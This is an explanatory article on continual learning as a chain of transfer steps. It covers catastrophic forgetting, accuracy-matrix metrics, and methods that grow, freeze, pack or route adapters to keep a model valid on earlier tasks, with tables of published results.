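# Continual Learning as a Chain of Transfer Steps: Can a Model Stay Valid on Every Earlier Task?

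## What a chain of transfer steps is, and what "still valid" means

Continual learning, sometimes called lifelong learning, is the field of machine learning that studies how a system can learn one thing after another and retain all of it. People do this without much thought. A pianist who takes up the violin, for example, can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, do it badly. When a network that can tell birds apart is then trained only on aircraft, it tends to lose its skill with birds, often quickly and almost entirely.

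A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and the first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each possible label. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. These start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training repeats the following steps many thousands of times. It compares the network's answer to an example with the right answer and computes an error, called the loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction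 that lowers it.

Training a network from random weights takes a lot of labelled data and computing. Transfer learning avoids this by starting from a network already trained on a related problem, the source task, and adapting it to the problem at hand, the target task. The usual method is fine-tuning, which starts from the old weights and continues training on the target data. A more cautious variant freezes some of the weights and trains the rest. *A Review of Deep Transfer Learning and Recent Advancements* (Iman, Rasheed and Arabnia, 2022) examined 38 applied studies from the preceding five years and found plain fine-tuning in 21 of them. In one of its examples, researchers detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy early in the pandemic, when labelled X-rays were still scarce.

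Ordinary transfer learning takes one such step, and only the target task matters, even if the adapted network no longer works on the source task. In a chain, a third task follows, then a fourth, and each step starts from the model the last one produced. Iman and colleagues consider such a chain to be continual learning, provided "the end model is still valid on all previous training sources". They think achieving this would bring artificial general intelligence closer.

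A chain of transfer steps is easy to build, but keeping the final model valid on every earlier task is hard. Iman and colleagues give no numerical test for "valid", but the natural reading is that the model still performs on each earlier task about as well as it did just after learning it. The condition also applies to a single final model, so keeping a separate fine-tuned copy for each task doesn't meet it. Chen and Liu (2018), in the chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* of their textbook on lifelong learning, list separate copies as a known option that does well on old and new tasks but needs N networks for N tasks, so storage grows with every step. Learning the second task also never improves the first copy.

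The idea is older than deep learning. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind", with each skill built on the ones before. Ring's agent, CHILD, learned from rewards and extended its own network as it went, so it could add to an old skill in the same way it had first built it. After solving one task, it learned similar but harder ones faster. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, argued that robots could learn to control themselves in complex surroundings in a reasonable time only if they carried knowledge over from task to task. They tried two ways of doing this on a mobile robot that had to navigate unknown indoor spaces and find and fetch objects. Thrun (1995), in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, found that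 in object recognition, methods that transferred knowledge generalised more accurately from less training data.

All three works are about how much earlier learning helps later learning. By 2018 the emphasis had shifted to retaining old knowledge, and Chen and Liu remark that most continual learning algorithms of the day were not designed to use that knowledge to learn a new task better.

### Catastrophic forgetting

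The loss got its name from a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" facts of addition (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had them all right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts (2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2) and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports that the score on the ones dropped from 100% to 20% within one to five passes of training on the twos, and to 1% five passes later. By fifteen passes, the network got none of the ones right. In the first passes, its answers went badly wrong even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

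People forget too, so McCloskey and Cohen also had a network repeat a 1959 memory experiment. In that experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually. The amount of training on the second list that left people remembering about half of the first left the network remembering almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding internal units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. The network learned both lists easily when they trained it on them together.

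A network that can hold both lists when it learns them together has enough capacity for both, so a lack of capacity cannot be the cause of the forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) also stresses this point. The cause is the route that training takes through the possible settings of the weights.

Even a network with two weights can lose an earlier task when it learns a new one. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the network's answer to an input (x, y) is ax + by. The first task has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 1. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally until a = b = 0.5. The second task also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only a affects this answer, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 0.5. The network now answers the second task correctly, but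 its answer to the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Yet the setting a = 0, b = 1 solves both tasks. Training on the second task alone does not steer the weights there, because the error it reduces does not depend on the first task. Alternating between the two examples does bring the weights closer to that setting. They move to (0.25, 0.75) on returning to the first example, then to (0, 0.75), then (0.125, 0.875), and so on towards (0, 1).

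The damage comes from a, which both tasks use. If the second input had been (1, −1), training would have raised one weight by exactly as much as it lowered the other. Their sum, which is the answer to the first task, would have stayed the same. Large networks have the same problem, but with patterns of activity in their inner layers instead of raw inputs. Where the patterns for an old and a new task overlap, adjusting the network for one changes its answer to the other. French traced most catastrophic forgetting to this overlap.

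Researchers knew from the start that learning a new task would interfere somewhat with old ones, but the interference is worse than Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986. They thought the many small adjustments made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. French describes the space of possible weight settings as having "weight cliffs", where even a short move ruins what the network had learned before.

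Giving each task its own weights would prevent the overlap, but networks need shared weights to generalise. A network can handle a new input because that input activates many of the same weights as familiar ones. Several early remedies made the inner patterns sparse, with only a few units active at a time. This reduced forgetting, but French reports that it also made networks worse at generalising to new examples and at telling things apart. In the same years, McRae and Hetherington found that, in domains with a lot of regular structure, training a network first on a random sample of the material eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning, presumably because new items then resembled what the network already knew.

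The general form of this conflict is the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep what it already learned. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* that biologists have studied this dilemma in brains and computer scientists have studied it in models. Freezing every weight prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, while letting every weight change freely allows the network to learn the new task well but makes it lose the old one. Most methods fall between these extremes, and those that reduce forgetting often make the network worse at learning.

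Animals may face the same dilemma. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. The rats adjusted no faster to the return to 40 seconds than they had to the change to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals side by side could later switch between them quickly. French infers that learning the intervals one after the other had erased the first, but the evidence is how fast the rats adjusted, not a direct measure of what they remembered.

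Whether a task counts as forgotten also depends on how quickly a network can relearn it. Some networks that fail every question on an old task can recover it after very little retraining, so part of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Later work showed that more of the knowledge is lost in other cases. In either case, the network is not valid on the old task, because users need it to answer without retraining.

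### Measuring a chain

Early studies of task sequences mostly reported one number, the average score over all tasks at the end. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, which also introduced the training method GEM, proposed a fuller record. After every step of the chain, test the model on every task, including the ones it has not reached yet. The results form a table, the accuracy matrix R, in which R(i, j) is the score on task j after step i. A chain of three steps might give this:

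| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After step 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| After step 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The diagonal, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, shows how well the model did on each task just after learning it. Below the diagonal are the scores on tasks already learned, and above it are the scores on tasks still to come. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato draw three measures from the matrix. With T for the number of tasks and b(j) for an untrained network's score on task j, they are:

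- Average accuracy: the mean of the last row, R(T, 1) to R(T, T).
- Backward transfer: the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks except the last.
- Forward transfer: the mean of R(j−1, j) − b(j) over all tasks except the first.

In the example, average accuracy is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.667. Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.40 on task 1 and from 0.92 to 0.70 on task 2, so backward transfer is the mean of −0.55 and −0.22, or −0.385. The model scored 0.30 on task 2 and 0.35 on task 3 before training on either, against 0.10 for an untrained network, so forward transfer is the mean of 0.20 and 0.25, or +0.225.

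This chain transfers well because each step gave the model a head start on the next task, which is the kind of benefit Ring and Thrun were after. But the chain is not valid, because the final model gets most of task 1 wrong.

The average of 0.667 does not show this. A chain that ended with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.13 would have the same average, even though it had kept the first two tasks perfectly and learned almost nothing of the third. Van de Ven and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% and 0%. The first model has failed at stability and the second at plasticity, so they would need opposite fixes.

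Backward transfer is a better measure, but it is also an average. If one old task falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while another rises from 0.50 to 0.90, backward transfer is zero, even though anyone who used the model for the first task can no longer rely on it. To count as still valid, a model should therefore have a final score R(T, j) no more than a small margin below R(j, j) for every earlier task j. The acceptable margin depends on the use. A drop of two points might be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that reads medical scans.

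A model can pass even this test without learning the task. If it never learned task 2, R(2, 2) is low, and the model stays "valid" on task 2 as long as it remains equally bad at it. The diagonal scores, R(i, i), must also be high. For this reason, the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues lists learning accuracy, which compares the score on the current task with that of a baseline model, as a separate measure of plasticity.

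Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer narrowly, as how well the model does on a task before any training on it, compared with a network of random weights. This does not measure whether the model then learns the task faster, or ends up better at it, than a fresh network would. They expected little forward transfer in their own experiments, because each task was described only by a number, which gives the model no information about the task. To capture the speed of learning, they suggest testing more often than once per task, even after every example, which would turn each column of the matrix into a learning curve.

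### What the model knows at test time

A network's score on an old task also depends on whether it is given the task that each test input comes from. Suppose a network has learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, and now receives an image of a 1. Classifying the image is much easier if the network is also given the information that it comes from the first task, since only two answers are then possible. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning problems by this information, called the task identity.

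In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task an input belongs to, and it learns a function from the input and the task to an answer. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't told the task, but it doesn't need to be, because the possible answers are the same in every task. An example is learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow. In class-incremental learning, the model has to infer the task as well as the answer. A network trained first on cats and dogs, and later on cows and horses, must be able to tell a cat from a cow, although it was never trained on the two together.

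The same dataset can be used for all three settings. Split MNIST divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. If the first pair is 0 and 1, the task-incremental question is "0 or 1?", and the model is told which pair the digit comes from. The domain-incremental question might be "odd or even?", and the model isn't told the pair. The class-incremental question is "which of the ten digits?". Split CIFAR-100 divides small colour photographs of a hundred kinds of object into ten tasks of ten kinds each.

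Van de Ven and colleagues ran both in all three settings. They trained a network on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, and for comparison trained the same kind of network on all the tasks' data at once, which is joint training. The scores are final accuracy in per cent, averaged over tasks:

| Setting | Split MNIST, in sequence | Split MNIST, joint | Split CIFAR-100, in sequence | Split CIFAR-100, joint |
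|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 78.8 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 98.6 | 18.4 | 46.9 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 98.2 | 7.7 | 49.8 |

Every row uses the same digits in the same training order, yet the apparent damage ranges from moderate to nearly total. A network that got the last pair of digits almost perfectly right and every earlier digit wrong would average just under 20% over five tasks, so the 19.9% score very probably means that four tasks were lost completely and one was kept. Here again, the average obscures the differences between tasks. A claim that a method "solves" forgetting means little unless one knows which row of the table it refers to.

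In the task-incremental setting, training a separate small network for each task avoids forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues tried this within the same total budget of weights and got 99.6% on Split MNIST and 76.8% on Split CIFAR-100. They argue that when the task identity is known, methods should have to beat this baseline rather than unprotected sequential training. Most of the methods they tested did not beat it.

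All these settings assume that tasks arrive one at a time with clear borders between them. In much real data, one kind of input gradually gives way to another, or an earlier kind returns. Van de Ven and colleagues call learning from such data task-free, and note that many methods rely on the borders, for instance to decide when to save a copy of the model. A chain of steps best describes learning when the tasks have clear borders.

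Joint training is the field's usual reference point, and the table shows why one is needed. A class-incremental score of 45% on Split CIFAR-100 would look like failure on its own, but it would be close to the best one could hope for, since the same kind of network reaches only 49.8% when trained on all the data at once. A chain that learned each task poorly to begin with can also hold every old score steady and still end far below joint training, so comparing a model only with its own past would miss the problem. Joint training is not a strict upper limit, however. In the task-incremental setting on Split CIFAR-100, one of the methods that van de Ven and colleagues tested finished at 79.1%, slightly above the joint score but within the margin of error.

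Since joint training works so well, the obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep all the data and train on everything again whenever something new arrives. Companies do roughly this. According to van de Ven and colleagues, continuing to train an existing network on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, so practitioners tend to retrain from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. Parisi and colleagues add that this rules out learning in real time, which a robot that learns as it acts would need. The computation also grows with every task, since the hundredth retraining has to go through the data of the ninety-nine tasks before it.

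## Freezing what was learned and adding new parts

Old skills need retraining because training on a new task can change any weight. Some methods address this more directly by freezing the network after each task, so that the weights old tasks depend on stay fixed. They then add new weights for the next task, and these new weights can build on what the old ones compute.

The argument for freezing the old weights is that it guarantees the same score on every old task, as long as no new unit sends its output to an old one. A unit's output depends only on its inputs and its own weights, so every old unit computes the same result as before, however many tasks follow and however little they resemble the old ones. In the accuracy matrix, every column is therefore constant from the diagonal down. This doesn't require storing old data or tuning a penalty.

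The two-weight network from the previous section, which had a = b = 0.5 after its first task, shows both the benefit and the drawback of freezing weights. Suppose a and b stay frozen, and the second task, in which (1, 0) should give 0, gets its own output, ax + by + cx, with a new weight c that starts at zero. Training lowers c to −0.5, so the new output for (1, 0) becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The old output, ax + by, still gives 1 for (1, 1). But there are now two outputs to choose from, and using the new one for (1, 1) gives 0.5, the same wrong answer that forgetting produced.

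### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known design of this kind in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016). They trained agents on one video game after another by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards it collects.

A progressive network starts as a single ordinary network, called a column. After training it on the first game, Rusu and colleagues freeze all its weights. For the second game they add another column with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in its own column and, through "lateral connections", from the layer below it in the first column. The lateral weights belong to the new column, so training adjusts them along with the rest. A third column reads from both earlier ones, and so on. Layer i of column k computes

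h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) · h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) · h(i−1, j) ), summed over all j < k

where h(i, k) is the list of outputs of that layer, W(i, k) holds the weights from the column's own previous layer, and U(i, k, j) holds the lateral weights from column j. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. Because the sum runs only over earlier columns, information passes from old columns to new ones and never back, which together with the freezing satisfies both conditions of the guarantee. If an old column is useless for the new game, training can shrink its lateral weights until the new column ignores it. In practice the lateral inputs also pass through a small extra layer that rescales and compresses them.

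Since the old games were safe by construction, the experiments tested whether old columns help with new games. Rusu and colleagues added up an agent's scores over the whole of training and expressed the total as a percentage of what a fresh network achieved on the same game. A result above 100% means that earlier learning helped, through faster learning, better final play or both. They used altered versions of Pong (flipped, noisy, recoloured or zoomed), twelve Atari games learned after up to three others, and 3D mazes in which the agent collects apples and avoids lemons. Each cell gives the mean and then the median:

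| | Pong variants | Atari | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen old network, new output layer only | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Old network, fine-tuned throughout | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | not tested |
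| Progressive, four columns | not tested | 141 / 116 | not tested |

The top row shows the harm of freezing too much. An agent that could train only its last layer did far worse than one trained from scratch, even when both games were versions of Pong. Adding new units at every depth fixed this. The progressive network's typical advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was small (a median of 112% against 110% on Atari with two columns), and the 491% for mazes reflects huge gains on a few hard ones. But the progressive network kept its skill at the old game, which fine-tuning gave up. Some of the benefit on Pong and the mazes remained when the first column was random and held no learned knowledge, though a random column did not help on Atari.

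In this design, learning a new task cannot damage an old one, but old columns can still make the new task harder to learn. In the Atari tests, transfer was positive for eight of the twelve games and negative for two. Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's choices depended on each layer, and found that transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and best when it combined old and new ones. They suggest that old features may lead quickly to a mediocre solution, or make play good enough that the agent stops exploring.

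The usual objection is that the network grows too quickly. Column k takes input from k − 1 earlier columns, so T columns need T(T − 1)/2 column-to-column links in each layer, which is 45 for ten tasks and 190 for twenty. The number of units grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of weights grows with its square, and using the newest column requires running all the older ones. Rusu and colleagues reply that most of this capacity is idle. As they added columns, the networks relied on a smaller fraction of the old features and needed less from the new column. They proposed trimming the unused capacity but left that to later work, along with the problem that someone has to specify which column to use.

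### Adding nodes to existing layers

Widening a network's existing layers is a way to grow it with fewer resources. *EXPANSE* (Iman, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for tasks that differ a lot from the source task. Early layers of a network pick out fine detail, and later ones combine it into more abstract features. If a new task depends on details that never mattered before, frozen early layers will not pass them on, and extra layers near the output cannot recover them. Iman and colleagues therefore add nodes (units) at every depth. They criticize progressive networks for adding capacity only near the output, which is not quite fair, since each of Rusu's columns starts from the raw input.

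Iman and colleagues planned to freeze the old nodes and train only the new ones, but they found no deep learning library that could freeze part of a layer. In their experiments, they instead trained the whole widened network, including the old nodes. To limit forgetting, they mixed examples from the source task into the new data, a method called replay that also works without adding nodes.

Their chain had two steps. In the main test, a network with layers of 300, 200 and 5 nodes learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4. They copied its weights into a larger network of 500, 300 and 10 nodes, whose other weights were random, and trained that on the digits 5 to 9 plus some of the old digits. They also introduced the task with a small set of clean examples, such as printed digits, before the full data. A second test did the same with ten kinds of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection. For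 comparison, they trained the larger network in the ordinary way on all ten classes at once. Accuracy in per cent was:

| | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on everything | 98.46 | 89.24 |
| Widened, with about two thirds of the source data | 98.52 | 89.43 |
| Widened, with 10% of the source data | 96.55 | 84.39 |

On digits, the advantage over ordinary training is six images in a test set of 10,000. The bottom two rows are more informative because the network grew by the same amount in both and only the replay differed. With less replay, accuracy fell by about two points on digits and five on clothing. Those figures average over old and new classes, so if the whole loss fell on the five old kinds of clothing, accuracy on them dropped by about ten points. Even the 10% replay was substantial, at about 3,000 old images.

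Iman and colleagues credit the extra nodes with keeping the loss small. They may be right, but they did not test a fixed-size network with the same replay, so they cannot separate the effect of the extra nodes from that of replay. They do show that replay was still necessary when the network grew without freezing. They did not test the frozen version, which is the one with the guarantee.

Freezing the old nodes would not have been enough to preserve the old function. When a small network is placed inside a larger one with random weights, new nodes in the first layer feed old nodes in the second, so the old nodes receive different inputs even before training begins. Those connections would also have to be fixed at zero.

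### Packing tasks into one network

The software obstacle was not fundamental, because *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) had held individual weights fixed within layers five years earlier. The method also addresses the complaint about growth by fitting new tasks into the existing network, adding only a new output layer for each task.

Large networks have many weights that contribute little. Mallya and Lazebnik train a network on the first task, then set the 50% or 75% of weights in each layer that are smallest in magnitude to zero. This lowers accuracy, so they briefly retrain the remaining weights before freezing them. They then train only the zeroed weights on the second task. The network still uses the frozen weights, so the second task can build on the first. They prune the second task's weights in the same way to free some for the third task. The system records which task first used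 each weight. At test time, a mask switches off all weights that belong to later tasks, which returns the network to exactly the state it was in when training on the chosen task ended.

They started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and added three tasks with finer distinctions. With 75% of each task's weights pruned, the error rates in per cent were:

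| | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (first task) | 28.42 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Bird species | 36.76 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Car models | 56.42 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

One packed network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate ones. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about two and a half points, but the initial pruning caused all of that loss, and nothing later could add to it.

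The cars row is relevant to the worry about distant tasks, because with a frozen body and a new output layer, the network got more than half the cars wrong. When Mallya and Lazebnik let training use the free weights in only some layers, the largest gain came from the convolutional layers, which are nearest the input. So Iman and colleagues were right about early layers. The solution is to leave spare capacity in those layers, which a mask over single weights can do.

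However, spare capacity runs out. Pruning 50% of the roughly 134 million weights in the shared layers after ImageNet left 67 million free. About 50 million were free after the second task and 37 million after the third. Having fewer free weights reduced accuracy on later tasks. The error on cars was 16.0% when the task came straight after ImageNet, 18.3% with one task in between and 19.9% with two. This damage appears only on the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, so it does not count as forgetting. Mallya and Lazebnik advise putting the hardest or least related task first, which helps only if the order is known in advance.

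The mask is also necessary because the new weights feed into old units. Mallya and Lazebnik tried a variant without a mask, in which they removed whole filters, the units that scan an image for one pattern, and cut every connection from the freed filters to the ones they kept. A single pass through the network could then serve all tasks. But they could free only about 30% of the filters without badly hurting performance on ImageNet, and nearly all of those were in the last layers. The network had room for one extra task, and it made more than twice as many errors on cars as it did with single-weight masks.

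### Adapters

Large language models have made freezing much more efficient. A model trained on enormous amounts of text already has most of the features a new task needs, so the added part can be tiny. The usual form is low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, they train two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, and replace W₀ with W₀ + BA. Because the rank r is small, the adapter can change the layer's output in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues reasoned that this would be enough, because earlier work had shown that language models can learn a task even when training is restricted to relatively few directions.

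A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. With one adapter per task, ten tasks add 7.8%, and it takes 128 tasks for the adapters to hold as many weights as the matrix. Growth is proportional to the number of tasks because an adapter normally takes no input from the other adapters. The disadvantage is that a new task can then use the original model but not what was learned on the tasks in between.

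*BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic version of the method, explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and run the result without extra computation. However, this gives up the guarantee, because the original model is preserved only as long as the adapter can be removed.

Adding a language to a model is a harder test, because the model must keep its old skills while gaining the new one. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Swahili, Urdu and Galician, one at a time, to Llama 3.1 8B, which supports eight languages, without any of the original training data to replay. Earlier studies had found that such models process text in its own language in the first layers, work largely in English in the middle ones, and convert back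 at the end. Their method, LayRA, therefore puts rank-8 adapters only on the first ten and last two layers and freezes the middle. LayRA reduces forgetting but does not rule it out, because they also trained the layers that convert text to numbers and back, which every language shares.

After training on Swahili, the models scored as follows on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%.

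| | Swahili | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| All weights trained | 45.5 | 52.9 | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| LoRA on every layer | 47.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| LayRA | 45.3 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

Training all the weights on Swahili reduced the model's Hindi performance to the level of guessing. Both adapter methods, LoRA and LayRA, avoided that, and LayRA kept more Hindi but learned less Swahili. Averaged over all the languages tested, LayRA scored slightly lower than LoRA when the new language was Swahili and slightly higher when it was Urdu or Galician. But Spanish still lost about four points, which many users would notice.

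A second step caused more forgetting. The LayRA model for Galician scored 54.0 on Galician, and 52.0 after Owodunni and Kumar also trained it on Swahili. In the opposite order, Swahili fell from 45.3 to 43.0. When they instead trained a separate copy of the original model on each language and averaged the weights, Galician stayed at 54.0 and Swahili ended at 43.6.

### Choosing the right part

If each task has its own adapter and every input is labeled with its task, learning a new task cannot make the model worse at old ones. But most users of a language model do not label their requests. One alternative is to keep all the adapters on and add their effects. O-LoRA, a 2023 method, does this after training each new adapter in directions that overlap as little as possible with the earlier ones. Each new adapter then affects every input, including those from old tasks, which breaks the second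 condition of the guarantee.

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in T5-Large, a mid-sized language model, on 15 varied language tasks from the SuperNI benchmark. In the first of two task orders, a single adapter trained on one task after another ended with an average score of 8.6 and had lost 48 points per earlier task. O-LoRA reached 27.9 and lost 17. GainLoRA, which trains a small gate for each adapter to control how much that adapter contributes, reached 46.8 and lost 2.1. But later training can make the gates forget too, so GainLoRA needs a further method to protect them.

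Latent-LoRA uses statistics instead of gates to decide how to blend the adapters. A language model uses a frozen table to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues average these lists to get one point per input, and describe each task as a set of bell-shaped clusters of such points. For a new input, the router calculates how likely it is to have come from each task and blends the adapters in those proportions. Latent-LoRA reached 48.6 with a loss of 0.01. Its adapters are also smaller, because training changes only a small square matrix between fixed directions taken from the original weights. Each task adds 147,000 weights, compared with 2.36 million for the standard LoRA in the comparison.

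A loss of 0.01 means almost no forgetting, but these tasks were easy to tell apart. Summarising a text and judging its sentiment use very different prompts, and the points for different tasks hardly overlapped. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues expect trouble with tasks that have similar inputs, such as two sentiment tasks on different subjects.

Images provide that harder case. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, built a similar statistical router for an image model with one frozen LoRA adapter per task. Their tasks are groups of classes from one collection, so nothing in the format of a picture reveals its task. The collections were CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects) in 10, and CUB-200 (bird species) in 10. The figures are percentages:

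| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router ranks the right task first | 88.0 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Final accuracy with the router | 88.55 | 73.33 | 86.99 |
| Final accuracy with the task given | 96.90 | 86.15 | 89.81 |
| Joint training | 92.90 | 81.69 | 87.79 |

Every adapter was intact in both middle rows, so the difference of 3 to 13 points comes from how the system used them. When given the task, the system applied one adapter at full strength, but with the router it averaged the three most likely adapters. The difference therefore reflects both wrong choices by the router and the effect of averaging. The system also classified some images correctly with the wrong adapter. Still, the loss was largest on ImageNet-R, where the router was least accurate.

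A router can forget even if it isn't trained. When a new task's inputs resemble those of an old one, the router may send old images to the wrong adapter, including images it used to route correctly. Heidari and colleagues' router, like the one in Latent-LoRA, also shares one measure of spread across all tasks and updates it at every step, which can shift old decisions. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on an earlier task fell by an average of 5.2 points from its best value, but by only 1.3 points when the correct task was given. Even those 1.3 points can be explained by the final classifier, which all classes share and which must change to accommodate new ones, rather than by the adapters.

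Choosing the right adapter is a more serious problem here than growth, which is usually the main objection. Growth is minor because 20 adapters took 24 MB, and finding the right one took a second pass that raised the time per image from about 28 to 48 milliseconds. Freezing stops tasks from interfering with each other inside the weights, but much of that interference returns in the choice between adapters when no one supplies the task.

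### Improving old tasks

Freezing a function keeps it from getting worse, but also from improving. If a later task teaches something that would help with an earlier one, the earlier one doesn't benefit, so backward transfer is zero at best. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, describes this as a general trade-off of such methods, in which isolating tasks can bring forgetting close to zero but tends to weaken transfer between them. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a chain in which skills build on each other, as Ring did.

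One reply is to isolate only the tasks that would interfere. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, freeze the whole language model and learn small edits to the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. If h is such a list, the edited version is

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R picks out a few directions, Rh is the current value along them, and Wh + b is the learned replacement. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. Similar tasks share one set of edits, and each task also keeps a few private edits in the deepest layers.

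To assign a new task to a group, Hossen and colleagues train on it briefly and check how much the resulting edits would change the model's answers on stored prompts from earlier tasks. They measure this change with KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence from the closest existing group is below a threshold, the task joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. During training, a penalty on the same measure keeps the new edits close to the group's current behaviour. Afterwards, the group's edits move only a fraction of the way to the new ones, w = s/(s + k), where k is how far the task drifted and s is a constant. They set s to 0.6, so a task that drifted by 0.6 moves the group's edits halfway, and one that drifted further moves them less.

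So CRAFT keeps the guarantee between groups as long as the system identifies the task correctly, but it has no guarantee within a group. On TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classification, summarising and code, a small Llama model trained with CRAFT lost an average of 2.4 points per task and finished at 39.5. With TreeLoRA, the best competing method, it lost 7.4 and finished at 36.1. On a larger Llama model, CRAFT's final score was only 0.17 points higher, which is within the noise. In a separate comparison, tasks that shared edits with a later task lost 1.9 points with the within-group penalty and 21.6 without it.

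Without task labels, CRAFT identified the task correctly every time on TRACE by averaging its predictions over several prompts from the same task. A user who asks a single question doesn't provide several prompts to average over. CRAFT also needs stored prompts from every earlier task to keep its classifiers up to date.

In exchange, old tasks can improve when a later task joins their group. In a sequence of 15 tasks, a later classification task raised accuracy on C-STANCE, a test of recognising a writer's stance, from 51 to 56. Accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 42 to 46 in the same way and stayed there to the end. Sharing also halved the number of added weights, to 6.4 million from the 12.8 million needed for one LoRA adapter per task. But 11 of the 15 tasks joined an existing group, and the average loss was 4.3 points, nearly twice that on TRACE. When Hossen and colleagues ran a sequence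 of three reasoning tasks on the larger Llama model, each task started its own group, so the tasks couldn't improve one another, but none lost accuracy.

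## Protecting one shared network with penalties and old data

Freezing preserves performance on old tasks, but the system then has to pick the right part for each input, and old tasks gain nothing from what the model learns later. A single fixed-size network shared by all tasks would have neither problem. It would take the same amount of compute to run after the hundredth task as after the first, and learning a later task could improve features that earlier tasks use.

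A single shared network can usually fit all the tasks, since training on them jointly works. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give a reason to think it could also learn them one at a time. Many different weight settings of a large network perform equally well, so at least one that solves the new task is probably close to the one that solved the old task. Some methods use a penalty to steer the weights towards such a setting and keep no old data, while others keep old examples or generate imitations of them.

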